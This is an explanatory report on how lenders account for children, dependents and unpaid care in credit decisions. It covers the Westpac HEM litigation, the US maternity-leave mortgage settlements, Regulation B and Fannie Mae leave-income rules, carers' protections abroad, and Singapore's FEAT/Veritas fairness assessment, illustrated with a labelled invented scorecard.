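ASIC accepted that Westpac could use HEM, but objected that a lender that relies on a benchmark assesses a typical household, when the law requires it to assess the applicant. Financial Rights (2019), an Australian legal centre for people in debt, listed the use of benchmarks in place of actual spending among the lending problems it still saw in its casework.

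Justice Nye Perram dismissed the case in August 2019. He found that Westpac had taken declared expenses into account through the 70% rule, and also held that the law did not require it to. In his view, what people spend now does not show how little they could live on, because someone who eats Wagyu beef with fine shiraz can switch to cheaper food to keep a new home. He wrote that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process" as long as it does not make unsuitable loans.

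The argument that borrowers can cut their spending works well for beef and wine but is much weaker for childcare, since a parent who stops paying the nursery may have to stop working. Perram accepted that an expense could matter if the lender knew the borrower could not reduce it, but ASIC had not accused Westpac of failing to ask about this.

ASIC appealed, but the Federal Court of Australia ruled against it by two judges to one in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020). ASIC argued in part that the software made no allowance for costs a borrower could not cut, such as school fees or support for elderly relatives. Justice Gleeson replied that the law let the lender choose the method, and that ASIC's examples were too general to show that the software would miss such a borrower. Justice Lee added that a rule with heavy penalties should tell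 lenders clearly which information they must use, and that this one did not.

Justice Middleton dissented. He thought a lender had to look at what a particular family spent its money on to know whether that family could spend less. He also suggested that lenders use the benchmark when a family declares expenses below it, and ask questions when the declared expenses are higher.

About 20% of the borrowers, with roughly 52,000 loans, had declared more than the benchmark. The other 80% had declared no more than the benchmark, so using it generally made the test stricter for them. The form also asked about holidays and gym memberships, so the 20% were not all families with high care costs.

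The case does not show that leaving out childcare was harmless. On the day before the trial ASIC dropped its claims that particular loans were unsuitable, so the court never examined a real family that had struggled. (A separate complaint about interest-only loans also failed, and all three appeal judges agreed on that.)

### What changed in the guidance

ASIC published *Regulatory Guide 209* in December 2019, between the trial judgment and the appeal. According to the law firm MinterEllison's summary, *Updated responsible lending guidance released*, lenders should start from what the customer spends now and which of that spending the customer expects to continue. They do not have to use a benchmark. The legal news site Mondaq quotes the guide's statement that benchmarks "do not provide any information about the individual consumer", though they can help a lender spot an implausible answer.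 Because HEM leaves out some kinds of spending, lenders should compare it only with spending on the customer's form in the categories HEM covers.

Bright Law's *Responsible lending case note* says Westpac and other lenders have changed their procedures. But Perram had pointed out that ASIC's guide cannot change what the law means. A lender that still ignored nursery fees would be going against the guide, but ASIC would probably have to prove that the lender had asked too few questions or that the loan was unsuitable. After the appeal, MinterEllison's *ASIC's appeal against the Wagyu and Shiraz responsible lending decision has failed* described a change in the law as unlikely while the government was trying to keep credit flowing during the pandemic.

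### Table, declared spending or bank transactions

An average cost per child is wrong for most families. If Elena's household lives on $800 a month, she can afford the loan with $100 to spare, but the VA table still puts her $103 short. Averages are worse for adult care, because some people pay nothing for it and others pay a great deal. The VA table adds the same amount for a father with dementia who lives with his daughter as for a healthy child. If he lives in his own home, the table apparently adds nothing for him, although the lender could deduct what his daughter pays someone to look after him while she works.

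The counterargument is that ignoring dependents causes larger errors. If Elena's lender left out both the children and the childcare, it would treat her like Marcus and approve her with $1,759 to spare. If her family needs $2,000 a month at today's prices, she would be $1,100 short every month. The VA called approving such loans a disservice to the veteran, who could lose the home, owe the government money and have a damaged credit record.

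Lenders can reduce both kinds of error by measuring a family's costs more directly, but each method has its own weak points:

| Situation | Table | Declared spending | Bank transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family lives cheaply | Overstates its costs | Accurate if the lender believes the family | Mostly accurate |
| Applicant understates spending | Makes no difference | Makes the loan look affordable | Lender will often notice |
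| Applicant pays for a parent's care elsewhere | Misses the cost | Includes it if the form asks | Includes it if the lender recognises the payments |
| Nursery fees end next month | Makes no difference | Applicant can explain | Software may assume they continue |

Tables are easy to use and hard to manipulate, but somebody has to keep them up to date. Australian banks, like the VA, had trouble with outdated figures. Before HEM, they used a poverty index that, according to the Federal Court of Australia, rested on American data from the 1960s. A benchmark can also be low by design. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, quotes the Melbourne Institute's description of HEM as "an extremely conservative estimate" of what families consume. "Conservative" here means low, and underestimating a family's expenses makes lending less cautious.

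Australian law already requires lenders making some small loans to obtain and consider at least 90 days of statements from the account that receives the borrower's income. The Adviser reports that an ASIC commissioner told a parliamentary committee about technology that could verify a borrower's information within 58 minutes. Ninety days of statements can still omit an annual school bill, and they cannot show that a grandmother looks after the children for free and might stop.

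Transactions also reveal far more than the cost of care. A lender that collects nursery payments to estimate a parent's budget can easily use them in its credit score too, so the parent loses points for children already counted in the budget. Better data may not help large families either. At the Spanish lender, it hardly changed the gap for borrowers with three or more children.

Combining the three approaches looks better than using any one alone. The VA's method of adding the actual childcare bill to a table of ordinary living costs is sound, although its table is out of date. Westpac had a more recent benchmark and asked about childcare, but left the answer out of the calculation where it mattered most. A lender could use a current table, add unavoidable care costs, and let frugal families show that they need less.

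### Default and access to loans

Residual income ought to help predict default, because it distinguishes between borrowers like Marcus and Elena when the debt-to-income ratio may not. Neither the VA's rules nor the Westpac judgments establish that it does. The VA based its table on spending surveys, and its explanations of the 1994 and 1997 changes do not compare how well the two measures predicted later defaults. An actuary gave evidence for Westpac about delinquency rates, but the trial judgment does not include his figures.

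To test whether residual income helps predict default, researchers could calculate both residual income and the debt-to-income ratio for the same borrowers and check whether adding residual income improves the AUC. Loans that supervisors approved as exceptions would be especially useful, because they show whether families below the residual income threshold repaid. Comparing VA loans with other mortgages would not settle the question, because veterans differ from other borrowers and VA lenders apply both standards at once.

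The effect on access to loans is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Suppose taxes take 18% of gross pay, utilities and maintenance cost $250, and housing payments and debts are at the 41% limit. Residual income is then

0.41 × gross pay − $250

A household of four in the South reaches the table's $1,003 with gross pay of about $3,060 a month. Families who earn more than that and pay nothing for childcare will usually reach the 41% limit first, so the number of children makes little difference to them. If the VA doubled its table to catch up with prices, the gross pay needed would rise to about $5,500 for the household of four, but only from about $1,690 to $2,760 for a single person. Many more parents would then need a supervisor to make an exception.

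## Parental leave and care work in loan decisions: the US mortgage cases

Caring for someone can reduce a borrower's income as well as add to household bills. In US cases going back to 2010, lenders and a mortgage insurer refused or delayed home loans because an applicant was on maternity leave, sometimes even though her pay had not fallen. Underwriters, the staff who decide whether to accept a loan's risk, applied these rules themselves, but software could apply them to bank records without anyone mentioning maternity.

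### Carly Neals and MGIC

In May 2010 Carly Neals asked PNC Mortgage to refinance the loan on her home in Pennsylvania. PNC required insurance against default because she wanted to borrow 90% of the home's value. It applied to the Mortgage Guaranty Insurance Corporation (MGIC), the largest US mortgage insurer. By then Neals had given birth to her third child and was on leave with full pay.

The Justice Department's complaint, *United States of America v. Mortgage Guaranty Insurance Corp* (2011), gives the government's account of what happened next. MGIC's underwriter asked for recent bank records. Neals's employer paid leave income by a different method from wages, so the records showed that she was on leave, although the deposit of $2,363.75 was larger than her usual net pay of $2,148.98. Neals explained that her income had not changed. The next morning the underwriter told PNC that MGIC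 could not proceed until she was back at work full time. Five days earlier, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, had publicly warned the industry about such treatment.

Neals's manager wrote that Neals was an active full-time employee, but MGIC wanted a statement that she had returned from maternity leave. On 9 August she moved from paid parental leave to paid vacation. Ten days later an MGIC manager let the application go through, noting that Neals had "returned to work from maternity" and was using vacation time.

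She was at home on full pay both before and after 9 August, so the rule did not protect MGIC against a fall in her income. MGIC may have taken the end of her maternity leave as a sign that she meant to keep her job, but switching from leave to holiday is weak evidence of that.

MGIC had no written policy on maternity leave at the time. After Neals complained to HUD, MGIC adopted one that accepted leave income if the borrower documented the amount, the expected dates and an intention to return to work.

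In April 2012 the Justice Department announced a settlement with a $511,250 fund for 70 people identified from MGIC's records for 2007 to 2010. Neals received $42,500, and the others received an average of just under $7,000 each. MGIC also paid a civil penalty of $38,750 and accepted new rules for women and men on paid or unpaid leave after a birth, an adoption or a foster placement. *Mortgage backer settles maternity lawsuit* (Lord, 2012) reports that MGIC settled Neals's separate class action without admitting fault.

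### Wells Fargo and other lenders

The largest settlement came in October 2014, after six families complained about Wells Fargo's underwriting policy for home loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration and about how staff applied it. According to HUD (2014), the bank agreed to pay the families a total of $165,000 and to set up a fund of at least $3.5 million for other applicants, enough to pay 175 people $20,000 each. It would add $1.5 million if more applicants came forward.

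Some of the women said they went back to work early to save their loans, and described losing time with their babies, searching for emergency childcare and having trouble establishing breastfeeding. One complainant, Lindsay Doyal, supplied several letters from her employer confirming that she intended to return, but Money reports that a loan officer emailed her that "moms often don't return to work after the birth of their little ones". Wells Fargo said it was settling to avoid a legal battle and that HUD had found no violation, according to Fox Business' *US says Wells Fargo will pay $5M to end inquiry into discrimination*.

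HUD had received 190 such complaints since 2010. One of the first involved Elizabeth Budde, an oncologist whose lender, Cornerstone, approved her mortgage by email. The lender learned from her automatic reply that she was on maternity leave, and refused her the next day. *Gender, Maternity Leave, and Home Financing* (St. Cyr, 2011) reports Cornerstone's defence that Budde had not disclosed her leave, and that it reaffirmed the approval after a one-day check of her pay. HUD (2011) announced $15,000 for Budde and a $750,000 fund for other borrowers.

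Delays can harm applicants even when the lender doesn't deny the loan. HUD describes a couple whose lender, Land Home Financial, wanted a full two-week paycheck before the sale closed, so the mother returned to work 19 days after giving birth. In another case, a navy veteran had to return to work before PNC would approve her loan. The couple moved in a month late, and the seller allegedly charged them $3,000 for the delay, according to National Mortgage Professional's *HUD and PNC Bank Settle Maternity Discrimination Claim*.

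Some lenders still made applicants on parental leave wait until they returned to work, even after earlier cases had been publicized. Goodwin's *HUD Settles Fair Housing Act Claims Against Bank* (2016), a law firm's summary, describes a woman on leave at full pay whose bank refused her a home equity line of credit until she went back to work. She received $40,000. The following year, a California credit union faced a similar complaint and agreed to refinance the couple's loan, according to Goodwin (2017).

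Two more settlements date from spring 2022. The Police and Fire Federal Credit Union, near Philadelphia, had provisionally approved a couple's renovation loan before it learned that the wife was on leave. She was receiving her full salary and had a firm return date. The couple's lawyers, Relman Colfax, say that the credit union never asked for that date and wanted at least two pay stubs from after her return. The credit union paid $50,000 in damages and legal fees. Weeks later, HUD (2022) announced that Bank of America would pay $15,000 to another couple, whom it had allegedly told to wait although the wife was receiving 80% of her salary. The bank admitted no violation.

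Most of these women were on full or nearly full pay, probably because such claims were the easiest to bring. The settlements are therefore less informative about applicants whose leave is unpaid. St. Cyr points out that many American workers have no right to leave, and discrimination law cannot provide the income or the guaranteed job that a lender looks for.

### Which loans and which carers the law covers

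When it sued MGIC, the Justice Department (2011) alleged discrimination based on sex and familial status. The Fair Housing Act defines familial status as someone under 18 living with a parent, a legal custodian or a person the parent has authorised in writing (U.S. Code, *§ 3602. Definitions*). The protection also covers anyone who is pregnant or in the process of securing custody of a child.

The Act applies to credit only where a home is involved. The U.S. Code's *§ 3605. Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* covers loans to buy, build, improve, repair or maintain a home, and any loan secured by one. A mother could therefore rely on it if she borrowed against her house to buy a car, but not if she took out an ordinary car loan. Elena, the veteran with three children in the earlier example, has this protection for her mortgage, but Dana would not have it for a credit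 card.

The Act's definition of familial status does not cover care for adults. A woman who takes leave to look after her father has familial status only if a child also lives with her. She might argue that the lender discriminated because of her father's disability, since the section on loans prohibits discrimination against "any person" because of disability and does not specify whose. But she would have to show that the lender refused the loan because of his disability, and not simply because of her reduced pay.

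Even on maternity leave, the courts have decided less than the number of settlements suggests. In May 2011 the judge in Neals's own suit dismissed her claims under the Fair Housing Act's section on loans and under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to St. Cyr. The judge let her continue under two other sections of the Fair Housing Act. Her case and the government's both later settled, and no court ruled in the government's case on whether MGIC had broken the law.

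### What a lender may do with the number of children

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every kind of consumer loan. It does not protect parents as such, but it prohibits sex discrimination, and its regulation contains rules on children that grew out of the lending practices of the early 1970s. Lenders then commonly counted only part of a wife's income, or none, because they expected her to leave work. Some would count her income if the couple supplied a "baby letter" stating that they were sterile or using birth control. St. Cyr cites congressional testimony about a Veterans Administration official who thought it un-American to count a woman's income at all.

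Regulation B now forbids lenders from asking about birth control, plans to have children or the ability to have them. But the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* lets lenders ask how many dependents an applicant has, how old they are and what they cost, provided they ask without regard to sex or marital status.

Another rule bars lenders from using assumptions or "aggregate statistics" about how likely any category of people is to have or raise children, or to lose income for that reason. The email to Doyal applied such an assumption to her.

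Suppose an applicant reports two children, aged one and four. A lender could use the answer in several ways:

| What the lender does | Car loan | Home loan |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts the actual nursery bill from the household budget | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deducts 10 points because borrowers with two children defaulted more often | Apparently allowed | Open to challenge as familial-status discrimination |
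| Deducts 10 points from mothers but not from fathers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Counts only 70% of her salary because mothers of toddlers often cut their hours | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Predicts a third child from her age and marriage, and lowers her score | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The second row is the main gap. Parents may default more often because their incomes fall. If so, a model trained on defaults would penalise them for the pattern that the regulation bars lenders from assuming, even if no one had calculated how often parents stop work. It is unclear whether the rule covers such a model, because a statistic that links the number of children to default isn't, on its face, a statistic about who will raise children or lose income. A cautious lender could leave the number of children out of the score and count only the cost of supporting them.

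### Part-time pay

Many carers work part time, and Regulation B bars lenders from discounting or excluding income because it comes from part-time work. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a lender that assesses how reliable this income is must use the applicant's actual circumstances rather than statistics about a group. A lender that doesn't make this assessment must treat the income as reliable.

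If two applicants each earn $2,600 a month, one working 24 hours a week and the other 40, the lender has to give them the same credit for income unless it finds something in the part-time applicant's own situation that makes her pay less secure, such as a contract that ends in June. It may not deduct points merely because her only job is part time.

The rule protects the source of the income, not its amount. If the first applicant earned $5,200 before she halved her hours to care for her father, the lender may assess her on $2,600. This limit is reasonable because she has to make the repayments from what she earns now.

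### The risk that a parent does not go back

Lenders had reason to be cautious in 2010. After the mortgage crisis, Fannie Mae and its counterpart Freddie Mac were forcing lenders to buy back loans with faulty underwriting more often. The Federal Housing Administration required lenders to establish that a borrower's income would probably continue for at least three years. A broker quoted by St. Cyr called it "just prudent underwriting" to approve the loan but delay closing until the mother returned to work. The journalist Daniel Indiviglio argued in *The Atlantic* that plans change once a baby arrives, and that the worst outcome of a strict rule is that the couple rents for another year or two.

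The worry has some basis. According to St. Cyr, only 58% of women were back at work three months after giving birth, and 79% within a year. But these figures do not separate out women who had a mortgage to pay, a guaranteed job and a written plan to return, who probably went back more often. Some of those who stayed at home would also not default, because they have savings or a partner whose income is enough.

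Requiring mothers to return to work before closing screens out those who have already decided to leave their jobs, but those who return could still resign the week after closing, as any other borrower could. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar point, asking whether anyone can know when a person who has a knee operation will be back at work.

Indiviglio's estimate of the harm also leaves out single mothers, who have no second salary to apply with. St. Cyr adds that if lenders distrust mothers' pay, couples have a reason to rely on the father's job, which makes the lenders' assumption more likely to come true.

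Neither side offers default rates for borrowers on leave. Lord quotes a Ms Smith as saying that companies had never tried to make a business case for refusing pregnant women, and that there was no reason to think new parents were a bad risk. Her first claim counts against the lenders, who hold the records, but her second also needs evidence. Lenders that changed their policies after these settlements could now compare default rates for borrowers they approved during leave with those for similar borrowers who were at work.

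### Assessing the return date and the pay

Fannie Mae's current rule shows how a lender can assess this risk without guessing whether a mother will return. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-3.3-09, Temporary Leave Income* (2026), a lender must treat a borrower on temporary leave as employed. The lender must also have received no evidence from the employer that the borrower lacks the right to return. If the borrower will be back by the date of the first loan payment, the lender can count the full regular salary. If not, it counts the leave pay and may add savings:

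qualifying income = leave pay + (available savings / months until regular pay resumes)

The total qualifying income cannot exceed the regular salary. In Fannie Mae's example, a borrower normally earns $6,000 a month and receives $2,000 a month on leave. The first payment is due on 1 July, and regular pay resumes four months later, on 1 November. The borrower has $30,000 and needs $18,000 of it to complete the purchase. The remaining $12,000, spread over the four months, adds $3,000 a month to the leave pay, so the qualifying income is $5,000 a month.

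The same borrower would qualify on the full $6,000 if she had $16,000 left over. If she had nothing left, the lender would have to assess a loan that may last 30 years on an income of $2,000, because of four months of low pay. Those four months reduce her total income over the first three years by only about 7%.

The strict result has some basis, because if the mortgage payment were $1,800, she would have $200 a month to live on until November. But the cash shortage is temporary, so a later closing date would solve it. If the first payment fell due when her regular pay resumed, the lender could count all $6,000.

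The rule applies to any temporary leave that the law or the employer accepts, so it treats leave for a birth and leave for a knee operation alike. It should also cover a daughter on leave to care for her father, whom the Fair Housing Act's definition of familial status leaves out. However, it applies only to mortgages that lenders want to sell to Fannie Mae, and it does not help someone who has given up work indefinitely to care for another person.

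### How software could penalise care without asking about it

A program could repeat MGIC's mistake with a rule as simple as "refer any applicant without a regular salary deposit in the past 30 days". Neals would have failed it, because her leave pay arrived on a different date and by a different method. A model that learns from bank transactions could pick up care from many such traces, though most have other explanations:

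| In the bank records | Possible sign of | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Salary halves for some months, then recovers | Parental leave | Illness, reduced shifts |
| Salary settles at a lower level | Part-time work to care for someone | A new job, studying |
| A carer's or child benefit arrives | Unpaid care or a child at home | Few, as the payer's name often identifies it |
| Payments go to a nursery | A young child | Paying for a grandchild |
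| Payments go to a home-care agency | An ill or older relative | The applicant's own illness |

These traces need not lower a score. Nursery fees might predict reliable repayment if parents who pay them tend to have steady jobs.

Income gaps are a more obvious problem, because a model can penalise them for longer than an underwriter would. Suppose a woman earns $4,000 a month, took four months' leave at half pay and has now been back for a month. A model that averages her salary over the last six months sees

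(4,000 + 4 × 2,000 + 4,000) / 6 = $2,667

That is a third less than she earns. MGIC would have accepted her after her first full pay stub. The model would keep understating her income until she had been back for six months, and it would not have her return date unless the lender asked for it.

Most evidence on models that use bank transactions is about their accuracy across all borrowers. The improvement Experian advertised for its cash-flow score, for example, is an overall figure, and it could be right even if the score did badly for parents on leave, who are a small share of applicants at any time.

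A lender could test for this by replacing the pay in the leave months with regular salary, rerunning the model and counting how many decisions change. To find out which past applicants had been on leave, it would have to ask some of them or obtain their employers' records.

Regulation B limits what such a model may do in the United States. The model may not deduct points because a deposit comes from public assistance, or value part-time pay below the same amount of full-time pay. If a mother missed a payment during her leave, the lender must, at her request, consider any information she offers to show that her credit history is misleading. But the regulation does not mention income gaps, and since the effects test was removed in July 2026, a woman can no longer use the regulation to challenge a neutral rule simply because it disproportionately harms women who care for others.

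### Carers' protection in other countries

Some countries protect caregiving more directly than the United States does, and several of them include care for adults:

| Law | What it protects | Covers credit? | Covers care for adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Human Rights Act | Family status | Yes, for banks and other federally regulated lenders | Yes, according to a tribunal in a case about elder care |
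| New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 | Family status, including responsibility for children or other dependants | Yes | Yes |
| Victoria's Equal Opportunity Act 2010 | Status as a parent or carer | Yes | Yes, if the person substantially depends on the carer |
| Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 | Association with, for example, a disabled person | Yes | Yes, if the adult is disabled |
| EU case law on association | Carers of disabled people, at work | Not directly | Yes, in principle |

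New Zealand's definition is the broadest. It also protects people without caring responsibilities, so a lender could not simply give parents extra points. The Canadian Act does not define family status, so the term's meaning comes from decisions such as *Johnstone* (2014), in which an appeal court held that it includes childcare obligations. That case and the one about elder care concerned employment, so a borrower would have to persuade a tribunal to apply the same reasoning to a loan.

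Discrimination by association means treating someone worse because of another person's protected characteristic. The EU's Court of Justice recognised it in *Coleman* (2008), a case about a British legal secretary with a disabled son. In 2025 the court extended the principle to neutral workplace rules that disadvantage carers of disabled people. Both rulings interpret an employment directive. The new Consumer Credit Directive refers to a list of grounds that includes disability, so a carer could argue that it also covers discrimination by association, but that argument is untested.

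British law already applies the principle to services, including loans. If a lender gave a man a lower score because he cares for his wife, who has dementia, he could rely on her disability, and the exception that lets financial firms use age would not help the lender. The parent of a healthy toddler could not make this argument. A new mother is specifically protected when using services for only 26 weeks after the birth, so if a lender refused her in the eighth month of her leave, she would have to argue that the refusal was sex discrimination.

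## Singapore's rule that lenders justify each personal attribute

In November 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published voluntary principles that let a lender use age, dependents or any other personal attribute in credit scoring if it can justify doing so. Laws against discrimination usually start from a list of protected traits, but these principles cover every personal attribute a lender uses. They do not specify what a justification has to show.

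MAS named its principles FEAT, for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints them. Under one fairness principle, a lender's automated decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the lender can justify those decisions. Under another, the lender should justify the "use of personal attributes as input factors". Under two more, firms should regularly review their data, models and decisions.

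The principle on personal attributes covers only what the lender enters into the model. If a lender drops age but scores how long the applicant has had their oldest credit card, it no longer has to justify using age. It may still have to justify the result, because the principle on disadvantage applies however the disadvantage arises.

A lender that follows FEAT has to find out what age contributes to its score, which the US exception for age does not require.

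### The Veritas method

In 2019 MAS announced Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and AI firms that would turn the principles into a procedure. McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, describes the result from the inside, as a member of Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that helped to write it. The people responsible for a system answer 18 questions about it, and an independent assessor judges how well the system fits the fairness principles. Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a presentation by an MAS official, divides the assessment into five parts:

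- A. What the system is for and where the firm uses it.
- B. Whether its data or model contain a bias that nobody intended.
- C. How far it puts some people at a disadvantage.
- D. Whether the firm can justify the personal attributes it uses.
- E. How the firm monitors the system.

In part A, the lender states what it considers fair in this case. McCalman recommends starting with the system's harms and benefits and the people who might experience them. A creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses loses a loan, while an applicant who gets a loan and can't repay it ends up in debt. The lender then picks a fairness measure that counts the harm it is worried about. Most standard measures treat every harm as equally large, but McCalman points out that losing a credit card is a nuisance for a wealthy person and may be devastating for someone short of money.

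Much of the calculation in parts B to D can be automated with AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit*, which is free, open-source software. Its credit-scoring tutorial takes a logistic regression that predicts repayment and checks it for bias by sex and marital status. The program

1. calculates the model's accuracy and several fairness measures,
2. shows how much accuracy the lender would give up for a fairer result,
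3. leaves out each protected attribute in turn to see how much it matters,
4. ranks the other variables by how much they contribute to the bias, which helps to find proxies, and
5. tries corrections, such as giving some past borrowers more weight or changing the cut-off.

The user decides how large a gap is acceptable. The tutorial uses a threshold of 80, which looks like the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's.

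The bank UOB and Element AI led the consortium's work on credit scoring, according to KrASIA's *Singapore’s MAS is developing fairness metrics for responsible AI adoptions*. McCalman explains that the published case studies used synthetic or open data because a real assessment would reveal too much about a bank's customers and priorities. Banks on the team also privately assessed similar systems of their own.

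One of the case studies shows that a lender can justify using an attribute if it helps the group at risk. HSBC simulated a system for marketing unsecured loans. Foreign nationals had been less likely to get loans in the past, so a model trained on that history might disadvantage them further. But Jamieson and Lai (2021), in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, report that leaving nationality out of the model raised foreign nationals' rejection rate, which gave HSBC grounds to keep the attribute.

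A possible explanation is that nationality helps a model interpret other facts. For example, a short local credit record is less worrying in someone who has just moved to the country. Age could help in a similar way. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board's model scored people aged 23 to 29 too low because it did not use age.

### An invented scorecard

The lender in this example and all its figures are invented. It scores applicants on income, savings, payment history, length of credit history, age and number of dependents. It identifies borrowers under 30 and borrowers with dependents as groups that might be at a disadvantage. It measures fairness by the share of good payers in each group whom the scorecard would approve, because refusing a good payer is the harm it most wants to avoid.

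Before running any tests, the lender writes down a standard. It will keep an attribute only if

- removing it would let through at least 5% more defaulters, with the same number of approvals, and
- using it lowers the approval rate of good payers in the affected group by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

It then scores 10,000 recent borrowers, of whom 600 defaulted, using the present scorecard and two refitted versions that each leave out one attribute. With each scorecard, it approves the 8,000 borrowers with the highest scores.

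| | Present scorecard | Without age | Without dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.760 |
| Defaulters approved | 280 | 308 | 281 |
| Good payers under 30 approved | 1,380 of 1,840 (75.0%) | 1,417 (77.0%) | |
| Good payers aged 30 or over approved | 6,340 of 7,560 (83.9%) | 6,275 (83.0%) | |
| Good payers with dependents approved | 2,970 of 3,760 (79.0%) | | 3,083 (82.0%) |
| Good payers without dependents approved | 4,750 of 5,640 (84.2%) | | 4,636 (82.2%) |

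Age passes the test. Without it, the lender would approve 28 more defaulters, an increase of 10%. Using age lowers the approval rate for good payers under 30 by two percentage points, which is within the limit. Good payers as a whole do slightly better with age in the model, because removing it would gain approval for 37 young ones but lose it for 65 older ones. If a default costs the lender $3,000 and a good loan earns it $300, using age is worth $92,400 on these 8,000 loans, about $12 a loan.

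The number of dependents fails the rule's test of justification. Without it, the scorecard approves one more defaulter, and the approval rate of good payers with dependents rises by three percentage points. Including it leads the scorecard to reject 113 good payers with dependents and accept 114 good payers without them, for almost no gain in accuracy.

This happens because the lender counts the cost of children twice. It fitted the scorecard to older loans, for which it had recorded only income. It now subtracts living costs, including those for children, from the income it enters, but the scorecard still deducts points for the children. The lender should have caught this in a regular review under FEAT when it changed its income figure.

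A higher default rate among people with dependents would not by itself justify using the attribute, because the lender's standard is based on what the attribute adds to the other inputs.

Next the lender looks for proxies by training a second model to predict whether an applicant has dependents from the remaining inputs. Suppose it predicts this fairly well, mainly from income after living costs. The lender can justify using that input because it measures what the household has left to spend. If the second model had relied mainly on type of home, the lender would have to run the same test on that input.

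For age, the lender also has to consider whether other data could replace it. Suppose the lender adds six months of bank transactions to the scorecard, and now approves 262 defaulters with age in the model and 266 without it. Removing age lets through only 1.5% more defaulters, so age no longer meets the 5% standard. Using age was justified only because the lender lacked better data. The lender might still prefer using age to reading everyone's bank statements, but it would have to justify that by privacy instead of accuracy.

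Finally, the lender records its standard, the results, the alternatives it tried and the date of the next test. In Li's outline, the firm produces a self-assessment report, collects feedback from internal stakeholders and then reports externally.

### Who decides what is justified

The fictional lender's standard is reasonable, but FEAT did not require it. Age would have failed if the limit had been one percentage point instead of 2.5. Dependents would have met the fairness limit under the tutorial's threshold of 80%, because good payers with dependents are approved at 94% of the rate for those without. The lender could then have kept an attribute that hurt parents and hardly improved its predictions, unless it also asked what the attribute was for.

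The choice of fairness measure gives lenders even more room. *A Human-centric Approach to Fairness in AI*, by timlrx, a data scientist and finalist in an MAS competition on the subject, cites a 2018 survey by Verma and Rubin that tested a logistic regression on the German credit data against many definitions of fairness. The model satisfied about half of them. A lender that ran every test before choosing one could almost always find one that its model passed.

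McCalman replies that no single measure suits every system, because each reflects a different ethical view, and that a regulator that imposed one would ignore the circumstances of the case. The people responsible for the system therefore have to say what they consider fair and provide evidence that they have achieved it. timlrx agrees that no single measure is right and proposes that companies put the benefits and harms before an internal review board.

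This is a good argument against a universal measure, but it doesn't justify letting lenders choose their standard after seeing the results. MAS could require lenders to set and publish their standard in advance, without telling them what it should be. It could also prohibit attributes that neither improve the model's accuracy nor help the group at risk. That rule would exclude the number of dependents in the example, whatever fairness measure the lender preferred.

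The difficulty also arises outside Singapore. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) define algorithmic fairness as preventing "unjustified inequalities". They consider distinguishing customers by risk necessary for a sustainable business, so they too need a way to decide which differences are justified.

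Another objection is that lenders are judging themselves. The assessor is supposed to be independent, but when a self-assessment goes to internal stakeholders, the assessor could easily be a colleague from another department. That colleague may catch mistakes in the analysis but is less likely to say that the bank's idea of fairness is wrong. McCalman suggests separating the two jobs. An expert can check whether the system meets its stated objectives, and regulators, ethics panels, customers or the public can criticise those objectives if the bank shares them. In 2021, McCalman hoped that institutions would start to publish their assessments. Unless they do, borrowers like those interviewed in Glasgow have no way to object to a bank's choice of measure.

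The industry's main concern is cost. Swiss Re, an insurer involved in the work, argues that firms should match the depth of an assessment to the system's risk, because customers ultimately pay for it. McCalman also supports lighter checks for low-risk systems, since a large bank may have hundreds of models. This argument is weaker for credit scores, which need a full assessment because they affect many people and can decide whether someone gets a home or a car. Refitting a scorecard without one input is also cheap once the lender has the data ready.

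### Caregiving and missing data

The procedure works poorly for caregiving, because lenders seldom record it. A lender's list of the personal attributes in its model will include age and perhaps dependents, but not unpaid care for a parent, so the lender has no caregiving attribute to leave out or to justify in part D. Carers might still lose points through part-time pay or a gap in their income. The principle on systematic disadvantage covers that, but the lender can't measure the disadvantage without knowing which applicants are carers.

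The lender could ask a sample of applicants, including some it refused, whether they are carers. If 8% of applicants are carers and 2,000 people answer, about 160 of them would be carers. If the lender approved around 80% of those, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so a three-point gap like the one for parents in the example could go unnoticed. To narrow the margin to three points, the lender would need about 680 carers, and so answers from about 8,500 applicants. Several lenders could pool their results, but they would have to ask about caregiving in the same way, and some carers would prefer not to tell a lender.

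For applicants on parental leave, a lender could rerun the model with their usual pay instead of their leave pay. This would take less work, but it would not show how carers fare as a group.

### What banks have adopted and the 2026 guidelines

Jamieson and Lai noted in 2021 that the Veritas method created no regulatory obligations and that it was not yet clear how well the principles would work outside simulated studies. The bank UOB says it has since set up a data ethics task force to make its automated decisions comply with FEAT. According to iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit*, the bank OCBC modified the Veritas toolkit so that developers could test their models faster and more often, and contributed its changes to the public version. Faster tests make regular reviews more likely, but a bank still has to choose to test age or dependents.

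The consortium revised its fairness method in 2022 and published it with the toolkit and methods for the other FEAT principles (MAS announcement carried by Mondo Visione, 2022). MAS then turned to AI risks in general, consulting on draft risk management guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, 2025). In March 2026, MAS and a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms completed a toolkit for managing those risks (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). The toolkit's central part is a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, according to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*.

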